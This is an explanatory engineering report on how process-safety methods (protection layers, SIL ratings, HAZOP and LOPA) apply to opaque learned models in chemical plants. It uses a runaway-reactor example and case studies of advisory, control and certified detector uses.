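# Verifying Opaque Machine-Learning Models in Chemical and Process Plants

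## How is a chemical plant kept safe, and what is a learned model?

Chemical plants, refineries and offshore installations handle materials that can burn, explode or poison people. Engineers control these hazards with layers of protection: a design that limits the hazard, automation that holds the plant at its operating targets, alarms, automatic shutdowns, relief valves and emergency plans. The methods for checking these layers assume that a competent person can predict what each piece of equipment will do.

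That assumption is harder to justify for learned models. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data, not from rules that an engineer wrote. Plant operators want such models because they can estimate quantities that no instrument measures. Many of them are also opaque, meaning that a competent person cannot tell from a model's contents why it gives an output or what it will do on new inputs. Opacity makes verification (showing that a system meets its stated requirements) hard, and it does not make validation (showing that the stated requirements are the right ones for the real plant) any easier.

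### A reactor that can overheat

The rest of this report uses one example, with illustrative figures. A pump feeds a reactant into a stirred steel vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat (an exothermic reaction). Cooling water flows through a jacket, a hollow shell around the vessel, and carries the heat away. The reactor normally runs at 80 °C. An alarm sounds at 95 °C, and at 110 °C an automatic shutdown closes the feed valve.

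The danger in such a vessel is thermal runaway. The rate of heat removal rises roughly in a straight line with temperature, while the rate of heat production rises exponentially, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a digest of lessons from chemical accidents. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise. The example reactor would therefore produce eight times as much heat at 110 °C as at 80 °C. If the jacket stays at 40 °C, the temperature difference that drives the cooling grows only from 40 to 70 degrees, a factor of 1.75. Past some point the cooling cannot remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it, and the temperature climbs until the reactant runs out or the vessel fails.

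Failure of the cooling system is the most common cause. A failed stirrer can be harder to detect, because a small region can heat up while the rest of the vessel looks normal. A similar problem occurred in 2012 in a 70 m³ tank of acrylic acid at Himeji, Japan. Acid stood still in the hot upper part of the tank and began to react with itself. The tank had too few thermometers, so the staff could not detect the heating until the reaction was well under way. The tank burst, killing one firefighter and injuring 36 other people. A thermometer measures the temperature only where it sits, which may not be the hottest point. In the example reactor, a learned model could estimate the temperature at the hottest point.

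### The layers, from design to evacuation

Safety starts with the design of the process, before any instrument is added. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Managing Process Safety* (2025) quotes the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz: "What you don't have can't leak." For the reactor, this could mean a smaller vessel, a more dilute reactant, or a catalyst that lets the reaction run cooler. These choices can conflict, since a plant that holds less material may have to run it hotter and at higher pressure.

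The process control system is the ordinary automation that continuously reads a thermometer, compares the reading with the 80 °C target and opens or closes the cooling-water valve to correct any difference. HSE points out that companies normally design these systems for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, and that accidents often result from their failure.

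If control fails and the temperature reaches 95 °C, the alarm alerts an operator to act. By engineering standards, operators are an unreliable layer of protection. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for assessing major-hazard sites, assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred. Failure is more likely when many alarms arrive at once, so the guidance asks designers to suppress or rank the less urgent ones.

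The safety instrumented system automatically brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has its own sensors, logic (usually a programmable safety controller) and valves. In the example, it closes the feed valve at 110 °C, but the reactant already in the vessel continues to produce heat.

A relief device is a spring-loaded valve or bursting disc that vents a vessel at a set pressure, before its walls fail. It needs no software or electricity, but somebody has to size it for the right accident. In one case in the European Commission's bulletin, an operator charged a resin reactor with 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient instead of the 20 in the recipe. The safety valve was too small for the runaway reaction that followed, the vessel burst, and three people died.

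The last safeguard is emergency response, which limits the harm after prevention has failed. It includes gas detectors, fire walls, dikes to hold spills, sprinklers, firefighters and evacuation.

Engineers credit a safeguard as a protection layer only if it works independently of the others. *Independent protection layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), requires that neither the event that starts the accident nor the action of any other layer can impair a layer. Plants can easily break this rule. If the 95 °C alarm and the 110 °C shutdown read the same thermometer, one broken thermometer disables both. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety gives the same example with a level sensor, and adds that even two separate sensors lose some of their independence if they share a power supply. When one cause disables several safeguards, the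 failure is called a common-cause failure.

A plant can also have safety layers on paper that don't work in practice. AIChE's *Safety is built in layers. Make sure they are in place* (2019) describes a 1999 explosion at a plant that processed alumina slurry. The slurry solidified if it stopped moving, so staff routinely disabled anything that interfered with production. On the day of the explosion, the pressure control was in manual mode, the high-pressure shutdown was bypassed, and workers had disabled relief valves because they leaked. A power failure then led to the explosion, which injured 29 people.

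### How dependable is dependable enough?

A safety function is one specific protective action, such as closing the feed valve when the reactor reaches 110 °C. One safety instrumented system usually carries out several of them. Engineers measure a function's dependability by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed.

Most of that probability comes from faults that nobody has noticed yet. A shutdown valve may sit open for years, and if it has seized, no one finds out until a test or an emergency. Suppose that a device fails in this hidden way at a rate of λ times a year, and that technicians test it every τ years. A fault that strikes at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

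PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

A valve that seizes once in 100 years on average and is tested once a year has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. Testing it twice a year halves the PFD. The PFD of the whole function is roughly the sum of the PFDs of its sensor, logic and valve.

The international standard for such systems, IEC 61508, and its counterpart for the process industry, IEC 61511, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the bands for functions that face less than one demand a year on average:

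| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The right-hand column is 1 divided by the PFD. With a PFD of 0.005, the function fails once in 200 demands, so if a demand arises once a year, a hazardous event occurs once in 200 years. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate such a dependable system, although railway signalling relies on it. For functions that face more frequent demands or run continuously, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

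Along with a number, a SIL sets how much effort developers must put into architecture, software methods, documentation and review. These requirements get stricter as the level rises. Lundteigen explains that both measures exist because a PFD gives engineers little guidance on how to build the system and leaves out some types of failure.

### Finding the hazards and sizing the protection

Engineers must identify possible accidents before they can guard against them, so the work starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of design, operations and maintenance specialists goes through the piping and instrument drawings section by section. For each section, the team combines a process parameter (flow, pressure, temperature, level) with a guide word (no, more, less, reverse, other than) and discusses whether the resulting deviation could happen. For the reactor jacket, "no" and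 "flow" give "no cooling-water flow". The team then lists the causes, such as a tripped pump or a valve stuck shut, the consequences and the existing safeguards, and rates frequency and severity. If the safeguards seem inadequate, the team assigns someone a follow-up action. The method depends on the team being able to say what would cause each deviation and how the equipment would respond, which is difficult when a learned model is involved.

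Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) takes the severe cases from the HAZOP and puts numbers on them. In the definition given by AIChE's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, the team takes one pair of cause and consequence at a time and uses predefined values for how often the cause occurs and how often each independent layer fails. Multiplying these gives the frequency of the accident. Suppose the reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the relief valve fails to cope one time in ten. The control system earns no credit here, since it cannot cool a reactor without water. Before counting the automatic shutdown, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

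0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year,

or once in a thousand years. Lundteigen reports that the offshore industry typically tolerates a single hazardous event of this gravity no more than once in 100,000 years. The shutdown has to supply the missing factor of 100, so its PFD must be 0.01 or lower. That sits exactly on the border between two bands, and Lundteigen's practice in such cases is to choose the stricter one, SIL 2.

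The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm and the shutdown share a thermometer, the team should credit only one of them. Crediting only the shutdown gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year, which is ten times the tolerable figure, even though the plant's hardware is the same.

### Random and systematic failures

The calculation above assumes that failures are random, which is reasonable for much of the hardware. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will corrode or a particular electronic part will burn out, but average failure rates across many devices are stable. Engineers defend against these random hardware failures with better components, regular tests and redundancy, such as three thermometers of which any two can trigger the shutdown.

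A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design, specification or data, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a plant changes its recipe and the new mixture passes the point of no return at 105 °C, but the shutdown setting stays at 110 °C, the shutdown comes too late every time, even though every component works. Using three thermometers does not help, because all three correctly read 105 °C. More frequent testing does not help either, because each test confirms that the valve closes at 110 °C, as specified.

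Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* follows IEC 61508 in classifying software faults as systematic. These faults are present from installation, rather than caused by wear, and stay hidden until the plant reaches a state that triggers them. The standard's defence is therefore a disciplined way of working (explicit specifications, restricted programming languages, independent reviews), along with what HSE calls diversity, which means using different technologies so that one flaw cannot disable everything.

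Engineers worried about opaque safety logic long before neural networks. Until the 1980s, safety logic consisted of electromechanical relays, and an engineer could follow the wiring. When programmable controllers arrived, Lundteigen recounts, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems, because software was harder to understand and verify. The industry responded in 1998 with the first edition of IEC 61508, which made programs acceptable by controlling how people write them. A learned model is more opaque still, because nobody writes the parameters that determine its output.

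### What a neural network computes

The learned model in the example is a soft sensor, which estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from readings that are easy to take. It estimates the temperature of the reactor's hottest point, wherever that is, from twelve readings: four temperatures inside the vessel, the jacket water's inlet and outlet temperatures, the flow and temperature of the feed, the flow of cooling water, the stirrer's power draw, the pressure and the liquid level.

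The model is a neural network, which despite its name is a long piece of arithmetic. Its building block is a unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number called a bias. With readings x₁ to x₁₂, weights w₁ to w₁₂ and bias b, that sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + b.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit might have weight 1 on the jacket's outlet temperature, weight −1 on its inlet temperature, a bias of −5, and zero weights on everything else. It outputs 0 unless the water warms by more than five degrees in the jacket, and its output rises by 1 for each degree beyond that. An engineer could easily see what that unit computes. Training seldom produces units this simple. Typically every unit uses all twelve readings, with weights such as 0.37 and −1.82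 that have no particular meaning.

Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If the network has two layers of 32 ReLU units, followed by a final unit that adds up the results into one temperature, it has 416 weights and biases in the first layer, 1,056 in the second and 33 in the final unit. The total of 1,505 is tiny by current standards. The zero cut-off in each unit makes the network useful, because without it the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of the twelve readings. With the cut-off, different units switch on in different states of the plant, so the network can follow curved and abrupt relationships by joining many flat pieces.

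Training sets the 1,505 numbers. The developers need examples in which the right answer is known, perhaps from a trial with a temporary rod of extra thermometers in the vessel, or from a simulation. They start with random weights, run the examples through the network and measure the error, usually as the average squared difference between estimated and true temperature. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce that error. The training program nudges every weight a little in that direction and repeats the process many thousands of times:

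new weight = old weight − (step size) × (rate at which the error grows with that weight).

Nobody decides during this procedure what the network should do when, for example, the stirrer stops. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, describe this as an indirect implementation of the specification. The developers specify the network's behaviour by choosing examples, so they have not specified what it should do in situations the examples leave out.

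A network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on other data, so developers divide their data into three parts. They adjust the weights on the training data and compare versions of the network on the validation data (a narrower use of the word than validation of a whole system). They then measure the error once on test data that played no part in any earlier choice. An average test error of 0.8 °C, for example, would be good evidence of the network's accuracy in plant states that resemble the test data. It would be much weaker evidence of its accuracy for a reactor at 108 °C with a failing stirrer, a state that probably appears in few records. AIChE notes that designers typically intend a safeguard to face a real demand less than once a year, so a well-run plant collects almost no data from the region where the estimate matters most. A difference between the conditions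 in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions instead of making estimates, without correct answers to copy. The model chooses an action, such as a position for the cooling valve, and a simulator or the real plant responds. A formula then assigns a score called the reward, for instance the amount of product made minus a penalty for every minute above 95 °C. Over many trials, the training program adjusts the weights so that actions with a high total reward become more likely. The resulting model is often a neural network of the type just described. The reward formula is the model's specification, so a badly chosen penalty causes a systematic fault in the model.

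### Three uses for one estimate

The plant could use the hottest-point estimate in three ways. The evidence needed is very different for each, even though the 1,505 numbers are the same, so later sections return to all three.

A learned model may advise the operator. Its estimate appears on a screen beside the ordinary thermometer readings, and the operator decides what to do. The 110 °C shutdown still runs on its own sensors. But an operator who trusts an estimate that is too low could fail to act when they otherwise would have, and the alarm layer in the LOPA would then fail more often than the assumed one time in ten.

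The network may control the cooling directly. It is then part of the process control system, and its output moves the valve without human intervention. If its estimate is too low, the valve closes when the reactor needs water, so the model could cause the accident. In a LOPA, such a fault counts toward the frequency of the initiating event. Under HSE's guidance, a plant can claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, for a control system that is not classed as a safety system. That rate is close to the figure for loss of cooling in the example. The independent shutdown is there to protect against such a failure.

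The network's estimate may also trigger the shutdown, with the safety controller closing the feed valve when the estimate reaches 110 °C. This is attractive because a fixed thermometer can miss a hot spot, like the one that went unnoticed at Himeji. But it makes the network part of a SIL 2 safety function. An estimate that is too high stops production unnecessarily, and one that is too low lets feed keep running into a reactor that is already overheating. Someone has to show that the whole function, including the network, fails no more than once in a hundred demands. The network's contribution to that figure can't be calculated with the formula λτ / 2, because the network, unlike a valve that seizes up, gives a wrong answer every time the plant enters certain states.

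## Where are learned models used in plants today, and do any perform safety functions?

Most learned models that companies have publicly described either advise operators or adjust equipment within limits that conventional systems enforce. Fire and gas detection is an exception, where a flame detector that relies on a neural network has been certified since 2009 for use in safety functions up to SIL 3. Most evidence about these uses comes from the companies that sell or run the systems.

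### A survey of British industry

HSE, the British safety regulator, has tried to map AI use across the sectors it regulates. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) draws on an anonymous online survey, run mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024, and on cases contributed by HSE staff. The researchers removed 47 of the 294 entries as duplicates, complaints about AI or wish lists. The remaining 247, of which 150 came from the survey, covered 14 sectors.

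A language-processing program then sorted the entries by comparing their wording with short descriptions of four areas of use. Entries that matched none of the four closely enough went into a fifth group.

| Area of use | Share of entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | drafting risk assessments, analysing accident reports |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% | driverless vehicles, warehouse robots, process optimisation |
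| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% | cameras that check protective equipment, fatigue detection |
| Maintenance | 3.6% | predicting equipment failure, inspection by drone |
| Other | about 33% | |

The shares are approximate. The program correctly sorted 84 of the 100 entries the researchers checked. A second, finer sorting put 6.1% of the entries under drone inspection alone, more than the first put under all of maintenance, which should include drone inspection.

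The 21% figure for control is also weak evidence about process plants, because a disproportionate share of it came from construction, logistics and manufacturing. The few process examples include models that set limits on fill levels and monitor for overpressure. Chemical companies were more clearly represented among those using generative AI to write safety documents. Some respondents also used it to help with HAZOPs.

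The four areas don't distinguish between advice, control and shutdown. At least one entry describes a protective action, in which a camera system on refuse lorries stops the bin lift when a worker stands in the danger zone.

Respondents worried that people would trust AI systems too much, lose skills and stop reacting to frequent warnings. They also expected models to behave unpredictably outside their training conditions and thought opacity would make accidents harder to investigate. Their safeguards included human approval of safety-critical outputs, separate safety systems without AI, automatic fallback and outside review. Chambers and colleagues don't report how many respondents used each safeguard, so it is unclear whether separate safety systems are common practice.

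For 23.5% of the computer-vision entries, the respondent could not name the type of technology. This matters for risk assessment, which HSE points out is already a legal duty for any AI that affects workplace safety.

The survey's respondents were volunteers whose knowledge of AI varied widely. The researchers had no time to pilot the questions, and they warn that the sample isn't statistically representative. The survey is good evidence that these uses exist, but not of how common they are. It also dates from 2024, before two of the three plant projects below became public.

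### Models that advise

Evonik Oxeno, a chemical producer, uses a system called COMPAS at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One application is the production of 1-butene, which takes a great deal of heat to separate from very similar molecules. Evonik said in November 2026 that engineers had built a physical simulation of the process, checked it against real operating data, and used it to simulate more than a million operating scenarios. They then trained models to reproduce the results. The simulation is too slow to guide minute-by-minute operation, but the learned models produce results in a fraction of a second. Operators see a recommendation on a dashboard and make the final decision.

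The company reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. It hopes for long-term savings of 9 to 18%.

Training on simulations is an obvious way to make up for a lack of records from rare states, which is also a problem for the example reactor. But the learned model inherits any error in the simulation, and operating data can expose such errors only in states that the plant has visited. The savings come from the margin that operators of such a plant usually keep to be sure of product quality. COMPAS helps them find how much of it they can give up. In the example reactor, however, a model that recommended running closer to a temperature limit would be using up a safety margin.

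Honeywell, which makes control systems, is working with the petrochemical producer Borouge on a more ambitious system. In January 2026 Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept in live production at Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) describes potential efficiency gains of up to 20% and a similar cut in downtime, but these are not measured results. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and automated decisions. In several pilots it predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes ahead. Neither announcement identifies which valves or settings the system may change without an operator, so outsiders cannot tell how much it controls the plant rather than advising operators.

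Five extra minutes should make the operator a more dependable layer of protection. But Honeywell also expects the system to give each operator more responsibilities and to let less experienced people run a plant as a veteran would. If the system misses a developing fault, the alarm then goes to someone who has more equipment to watch and less experience of handling faults without help. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) team would need to justify using the usual failure rate of one in ten for that operator.

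### A model that moves two valves

A learned model had been running part of a Japanese petrochemical plant for about four years when Borouge's chief operating officer called the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. At the plant, in Yokkaichi, ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not managed this, but a reinforcement-learning model from Yokogawa, another maker of control systems, now does it.

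The companies introduced the model in stages, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the model on it. Engineers reviewed the model's actions and had it trained further if they found its behaviour hard to explain. For six months it only made recommendations, which operators checked and entered by hand. The model then controlled the valves from 17 January to 21 February 2022, running for 840 hours without a manual takeover or substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that the system had been formally adopted after almost another year of operation, and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

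Fixed rules limit what the model may do. The plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active, and operators can switch the model off and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the model would count as a possible cause of an accident, not as a barrier.

In Yokogawa's customer case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since become comfortable with it, and another staff member puts its reliability at 100%. Their comfort came from experience with the model, since nobody had found a way to work out its reasons by inspecting its contents.

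Sakura reported more than four years of operation without model-related problems. Four years is about 35,000 hours, which is too short to demonstrate even the modest limit in HSE's guidance for ordinary control systems, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The evidence also may not all concern the same model. In 2023 Yokogawa said that one model had stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, and cited this as a sign of robustness. According to the later case study, a new version started up in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. These may have been different shutdowns, but a plant that replaces its model cannot simply count the old model's record as evidence for the new one.

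### A neural network inside a certified detector

The third use, in which a model's output triggers a protective action, exists in a commercial product, the FL4000H flame detector from General Monitors (now part of MSA Safety). The company was already advertising the first version for refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms when it announced the detector's approval for hazardous areas (General Monitors, 2006). The detector measures infrared light, and a neural network classifies the pattern as a fire or as something harmless, such as sunlight, lightning or arc welding. When the detector signals an alarm, its output current rises to 20 milliamperes, and a safety controller can respond by shutting down equipment or releasing an extinguishing agent.

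*Flame detection system*, a patent application, describes an example of such a detector. Its four sensors measure different infrared wavelengths, including 4.3 microns, where the hot carbon dioxide in a flame emits most strongly, and 2.2 microns, which picks up background radiation. The electronics calculate how the frequencies in the signals change over time, and a neural network with only four to eight units in its middle layer classifies the result. The developers trained the network on 30-second recordings of flames, false-alarm sources and quiet conditions, then copied the finished weights into every detector of the same model. They found that a network trained on a butane lighter, a propane torch and burning heptane also recognised methane, petrol and other flames.

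FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024), first issued in April 2009, certifies the FL4000H detector for use in low-demand safety functions up to SIL 3. It covers three parts of the standard, including the one on software, and lists the detector's probability of failure on demand as 0.000024, about a fortieth of what SIL 3 allows for a whole safety function.

The other figures on the certificate show where that number comes from. The detector develops 1.28 hidden dangerous faults per 100 million hours, and technicians test it every 90 days, or 2,160 hours. It also develops 2.5 dangerous faults per million hours that its own diagnostics reveal, each of which puts it out of action for a four-hour repair. Adding the two contributions gives

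PFD ≈ (1.28 × 10⁻⁸ × 2,160 / 2) + (2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 4) ≈ 0.000014 + 0.000010 = 0.000024.

The certified PFD covers only equipment faults. It excludes the chance that a fully working detector classifies a real fire as welding. If the network made that mistake in one fire out of a thousand, misclassification would use up the whole SIL 3 allowance and be about forty times the certified PFD. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) openly describes the calculation as a failure rate prediction. Leaving out misclassification is also consistent with IEC 61508, which treats software faults as systematic.

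The network may still recognise fires well. MSA Safety's *FL4000 Brochure* (2024) also lists approval under EN 54-10, the European product standard for flame detectors. Flame detection is a favourable case for a learned model because the network is small, burning gives it a strong physical signal, and it does the same job at every site. Most importantly, developers can produce real examples as often as they like by lighting a fire in front of the sensor. The hottest-point estimator shares only the small size. It serves one particular reactor, and developers won't start a runaway reaction in a working plant to check whether the estimate keeps up with the temperature.

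Besides the FL4000H, there is the Observer-i, which detects gas leaks by their ultrasonic noise. In its classic mode it responds to loudness, and in another mode a neural network separates leaks from background noise. The *Observer i Data Sheet* (2024) lists certification to SIL 3. Outside the process industries, Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a SIL 1 certificate for a camera sensor that stops a machine when it detects a person nearby. The company calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind.

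All of these products are sensors. The FL4000H certificate covers a component that contains a learned model, but not the logic and valve needed to complete a safety function. It therefore does not show that a shutdown that closes a reactor's feed valve based on a neural network's estimate has been certified. A site that buys such a detector as a sealed instrument may not realise that its safety system now contains a neural network.

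### The accident record

Neither Chambers and colleagues nor the companies behind the three plant projects describe a process accident caused by a learned model. This is weak evidence of safety, because the survey's questions were about potential risks, not past accidents, and companies have little reason to mention failures while promoting a system. Investigators could also easily attribute an accident to operator error if the operator had acted on a model's wrong estimate.

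The frequency of alarms, shutdowns and operators switching a model off would be a much better measure of its dependability than accidents, while so few plants use these models and conventional shutdowns back them up. A bad decision by the model at Yokkaichi should lead to one of these interventions well before anyone gets hurt. ENEOS reports that operators never had to take over during the 35-day test, but its account of the four years since then includes no such count.

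## What exactly is opaque about a learned model?

An engineer who has a trained network's file can inspect everything in it. The 1,505 weights and biases of the hottest-point estimator would fit on a few printed pages, and the engineer could reproduce any estimate with a calculator. But no part of those pages corresponds to a requirement, so the engineer can't check the network the way they would check a written program.

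### A written rule and a trained network

The reactor's conventional shutdown rule is one line of code that closes the feed valve if the temperature is 110 °C or higher. A reviewer can compare that line with the sentence of the specification it implements. A tester who tries 109, 110 and 111 °C can be confident about 140 °C, because the code contains no other branch. If a new recipe requires shutdown at 105 °C, an engineer changes one number and knows exactly what the change affects.

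Suppose the specification also requires that the network's estimate never fall more than 3 °C below the true temperature of the hottest point. None of the 1,505 numbers represents that limit, and no group of units enforces it. If a test shows that the estimate is 6 °C too low whenever the stirrer slows down, the developers can't find and correct the part that deals with the stirrer. They have to add examples and retrain the network. Retraining changes most of the weights, so the new network may be wrong in states where the old one was accurate.

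A single unit is easy to understand. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) points out that a ReLU amounts to an if-then-else statement, much like the shutdown rule. The difficulty comes from combining many units. Each unit in the first layer divides the possible readings into those that switch it on and those that don't. With twelve readings, 32 such divisions can create up to about 460 million regions, and the second layer divides these further. Inside any region, the network computes a weighted sum of the twelve readings, which an engineer could easily interpret. But if a network came close to that maximum, three years of minute-by-minute records would leave more than 99% of its regions without a single example.

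Software researchers have looked for a substitute for the link between requirement and code. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) asked whether the links should lead to specific parts of a network or to the training examples. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* proposed linking each neuron to the conditions that activate it, which would work only for neurons whose weights have a clear meaning. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argued that the problem starts earlier, because people tend to use networks for tasks whose requirements they can't break down into detailed ones.

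### How design intent gets lost

In conventional development, engineers break a system requirement down into detailed requirements, turn those into a design and then code, and check each stage against the one before. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard to Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, argues that this sequence is interrupted at the learned component. The training data act as the specification, so any difference between them and what the designer meant goes into the weights, and there is no detailed design in which a reviewer could notice it.

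This also makes failures hard to classify. They are systematic in principle, like other software failures, but nobody can list the inputs that cause them, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random. This is awkward because many methods for random failures trace a system's failure to a failed component, and attributing a network's failure to particular weights is often meaningless. A failure rate also holds only for a particular mix of plant states, so a network that is wrong in one ordinary state out of a thousand could still be wrong every time the stirrer stops.

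Adelard concludes that AI components can't currently match the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications. Much of its argument concerns tasks such as recognising objects in images, where inputs are vast and the right answer can be a matter of judgement. The hottest-point estimator is a much easier case, since it has twelve inputs and engineers can check its answer with a temporary thermometer. Its small size makes some kinds of analysis feasible, but engineers still can't trace its weights back to a requirement.

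### Four problems under one name

People who call a model a black box may mean any of four things. Making the model readable would solve only some of them.

| Problem | What would happen if the model were readable |
|---|---|
| The vendor keeps the model secret | It would remain until the vendor disclosed the model |
| The model is too big to understand | It would disappear |
| Nobody has written down what the model should do | It would remain, although reviewers could spot odd behaviour more easily |
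| Nobody knows how the model behaves outside its training data | Engineers could work out its output, but not whether the output is right |

Secrecy is a commercial matter, separate from whether a model can be interpreted. The manufacturer of the FL4000H flame detector, for example, has the network's weights and could disclose them, but a buyer would still find the numbers hard to interpret. A vendor can also keep a one-line formula secret. Secrecy about training data can matter as much, because a buyer who doesn't know the data can't judge which plant states they cover. Adelard also warns that models from third parties may contain backdoors, which make them misbehave under specific conditions.

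Size is the most obvious problem in networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, but even the estimator's 1,505 parameters can be too many to interpret.

It is easy to confuse a model that has no written specification with one that is unreadable. IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a 2022 summary from a British engineering institution, states that AI software is too complex for detailed requirements and that there is no defined model to interrogate. The second claim is wrong if taken literally, since a trained network is a precisely defined formula. The first has exceptions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on aviation certification, describes networks that must reproduce existing lookup tables. The tables are a complete specification, so developers can establish the network's behaviour by running it on every entry and storing each deviation, without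 understanding its weights.

No such table exists for the reactor. If engineers rounded each of the twelve readings to one of 100 values, there would be 10²⁴ combinations, and nobody knows the correct temperature for most of them. This is also why a readable model would only partly solve the problem of behaviour outside the training data. Engineers could calculate its estimate for a reactor at 108 °C with a failed stirrer, but they would still need a measurement or a trustworthy simulation to check that estimate.

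### The same input gives the same output

A neural network with fixed weights is normally deterministic, although engineers sometimes object that it isn't. The estimator only does arithmetic, so the same twelve readings produce the same temperature every time. Adelard agrees that AI components are as deterministic as any other software.

A fixed estimator does not choose its outputs at random, but several facts about machine learning can make it seem to. Training usually starts from random weights, so two training runs produce two different networks. Some models continue to learn during operation, which changes their weights. Developers often set chatbots to pick words partly at random. Processors that add numbers in a varying order can also change the last digits of a result, which would matter only if the estimate were almost exactly 110 °C.

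Determinism helps after an incident because investigators can feed the recorded readings into the network and reproduce its estimate. But it also means that a vote among three copies won't correct a wrong estimate, because all three will make the same error.

### Two thermocouples that always agreed

A much smaller model shows why we can't infer from good accuracy how a model uses its inputs. Suppose two thermocouples (electrical thermometers) sit side by side at the hottest point, and a model has to estimate the temperature there from their readings, x₁ and x₂. The two readings agree in all the plant's records. The estimate could be x₁, x₂ or the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, and all three would fit the records equally well.

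Now the reactor reaches 112 °C, and one thermocouple comes loose and reads 20 °C. The feed valve should close at 110 °C.

| Model | Both work | Sensor 1 reads 20 °C | Sensor 2 reads 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 112 | 20 | 112 |
| x₂ | 112 | 112 | 20 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 112 | 66 | 66 |
| the higher of x₁ and x₂ | 112 | 112 | 112 |

When sensor 1 fails low, the models x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 leave the feed valve open. The model x₂ closes it, but only because it doesn't use the failed sensor. The rule in the last row, which an engineer might write, handles either sensor failing low but causes a needless shutdown if one fails high. It fits the records as well as the other models do.

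The estimate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If both readings always equal x in the records, this becomes (w₁ + w₂)x, so the records determine only the sum of the weights, which must be 1. The error changes at the same rate with w₁ as with w₂, so training changes both weights by the same amount and preserves their difference. A model that starts with weights of 0.9 and −0.5 ends with 1.2 and −0.2, and one that starts with −0.5 and 0.9 ends with −0.2 and 1.2. When sensor 1 reads 20 °C and sensor 2 reads 112 °C, the first model estimates 1.6 °C and the second 130.4 °C, so the random starting weights alone determine whether the feed valve closes.

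Testing on held-back records can't distinguish the models, because the sensors agree in those records too, so every model has exactly the same error. Even a million more records of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few from a time when one sensor had failed and the true temperature was known would be enough to tell the models apart. More generally, Adelard points out that test data split off from the training data can't reveal gaps that both share, and that sensor failures make up a tiny fraction of real data.

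Real thermocouples never agree perfectly. If each has independent random errors of about 0.2 °C, averaging two readings reduces the error to about 0.14 °C. The average would then fit the records slightly better, for a reason unrelated to how it behaves when a sensor fails.

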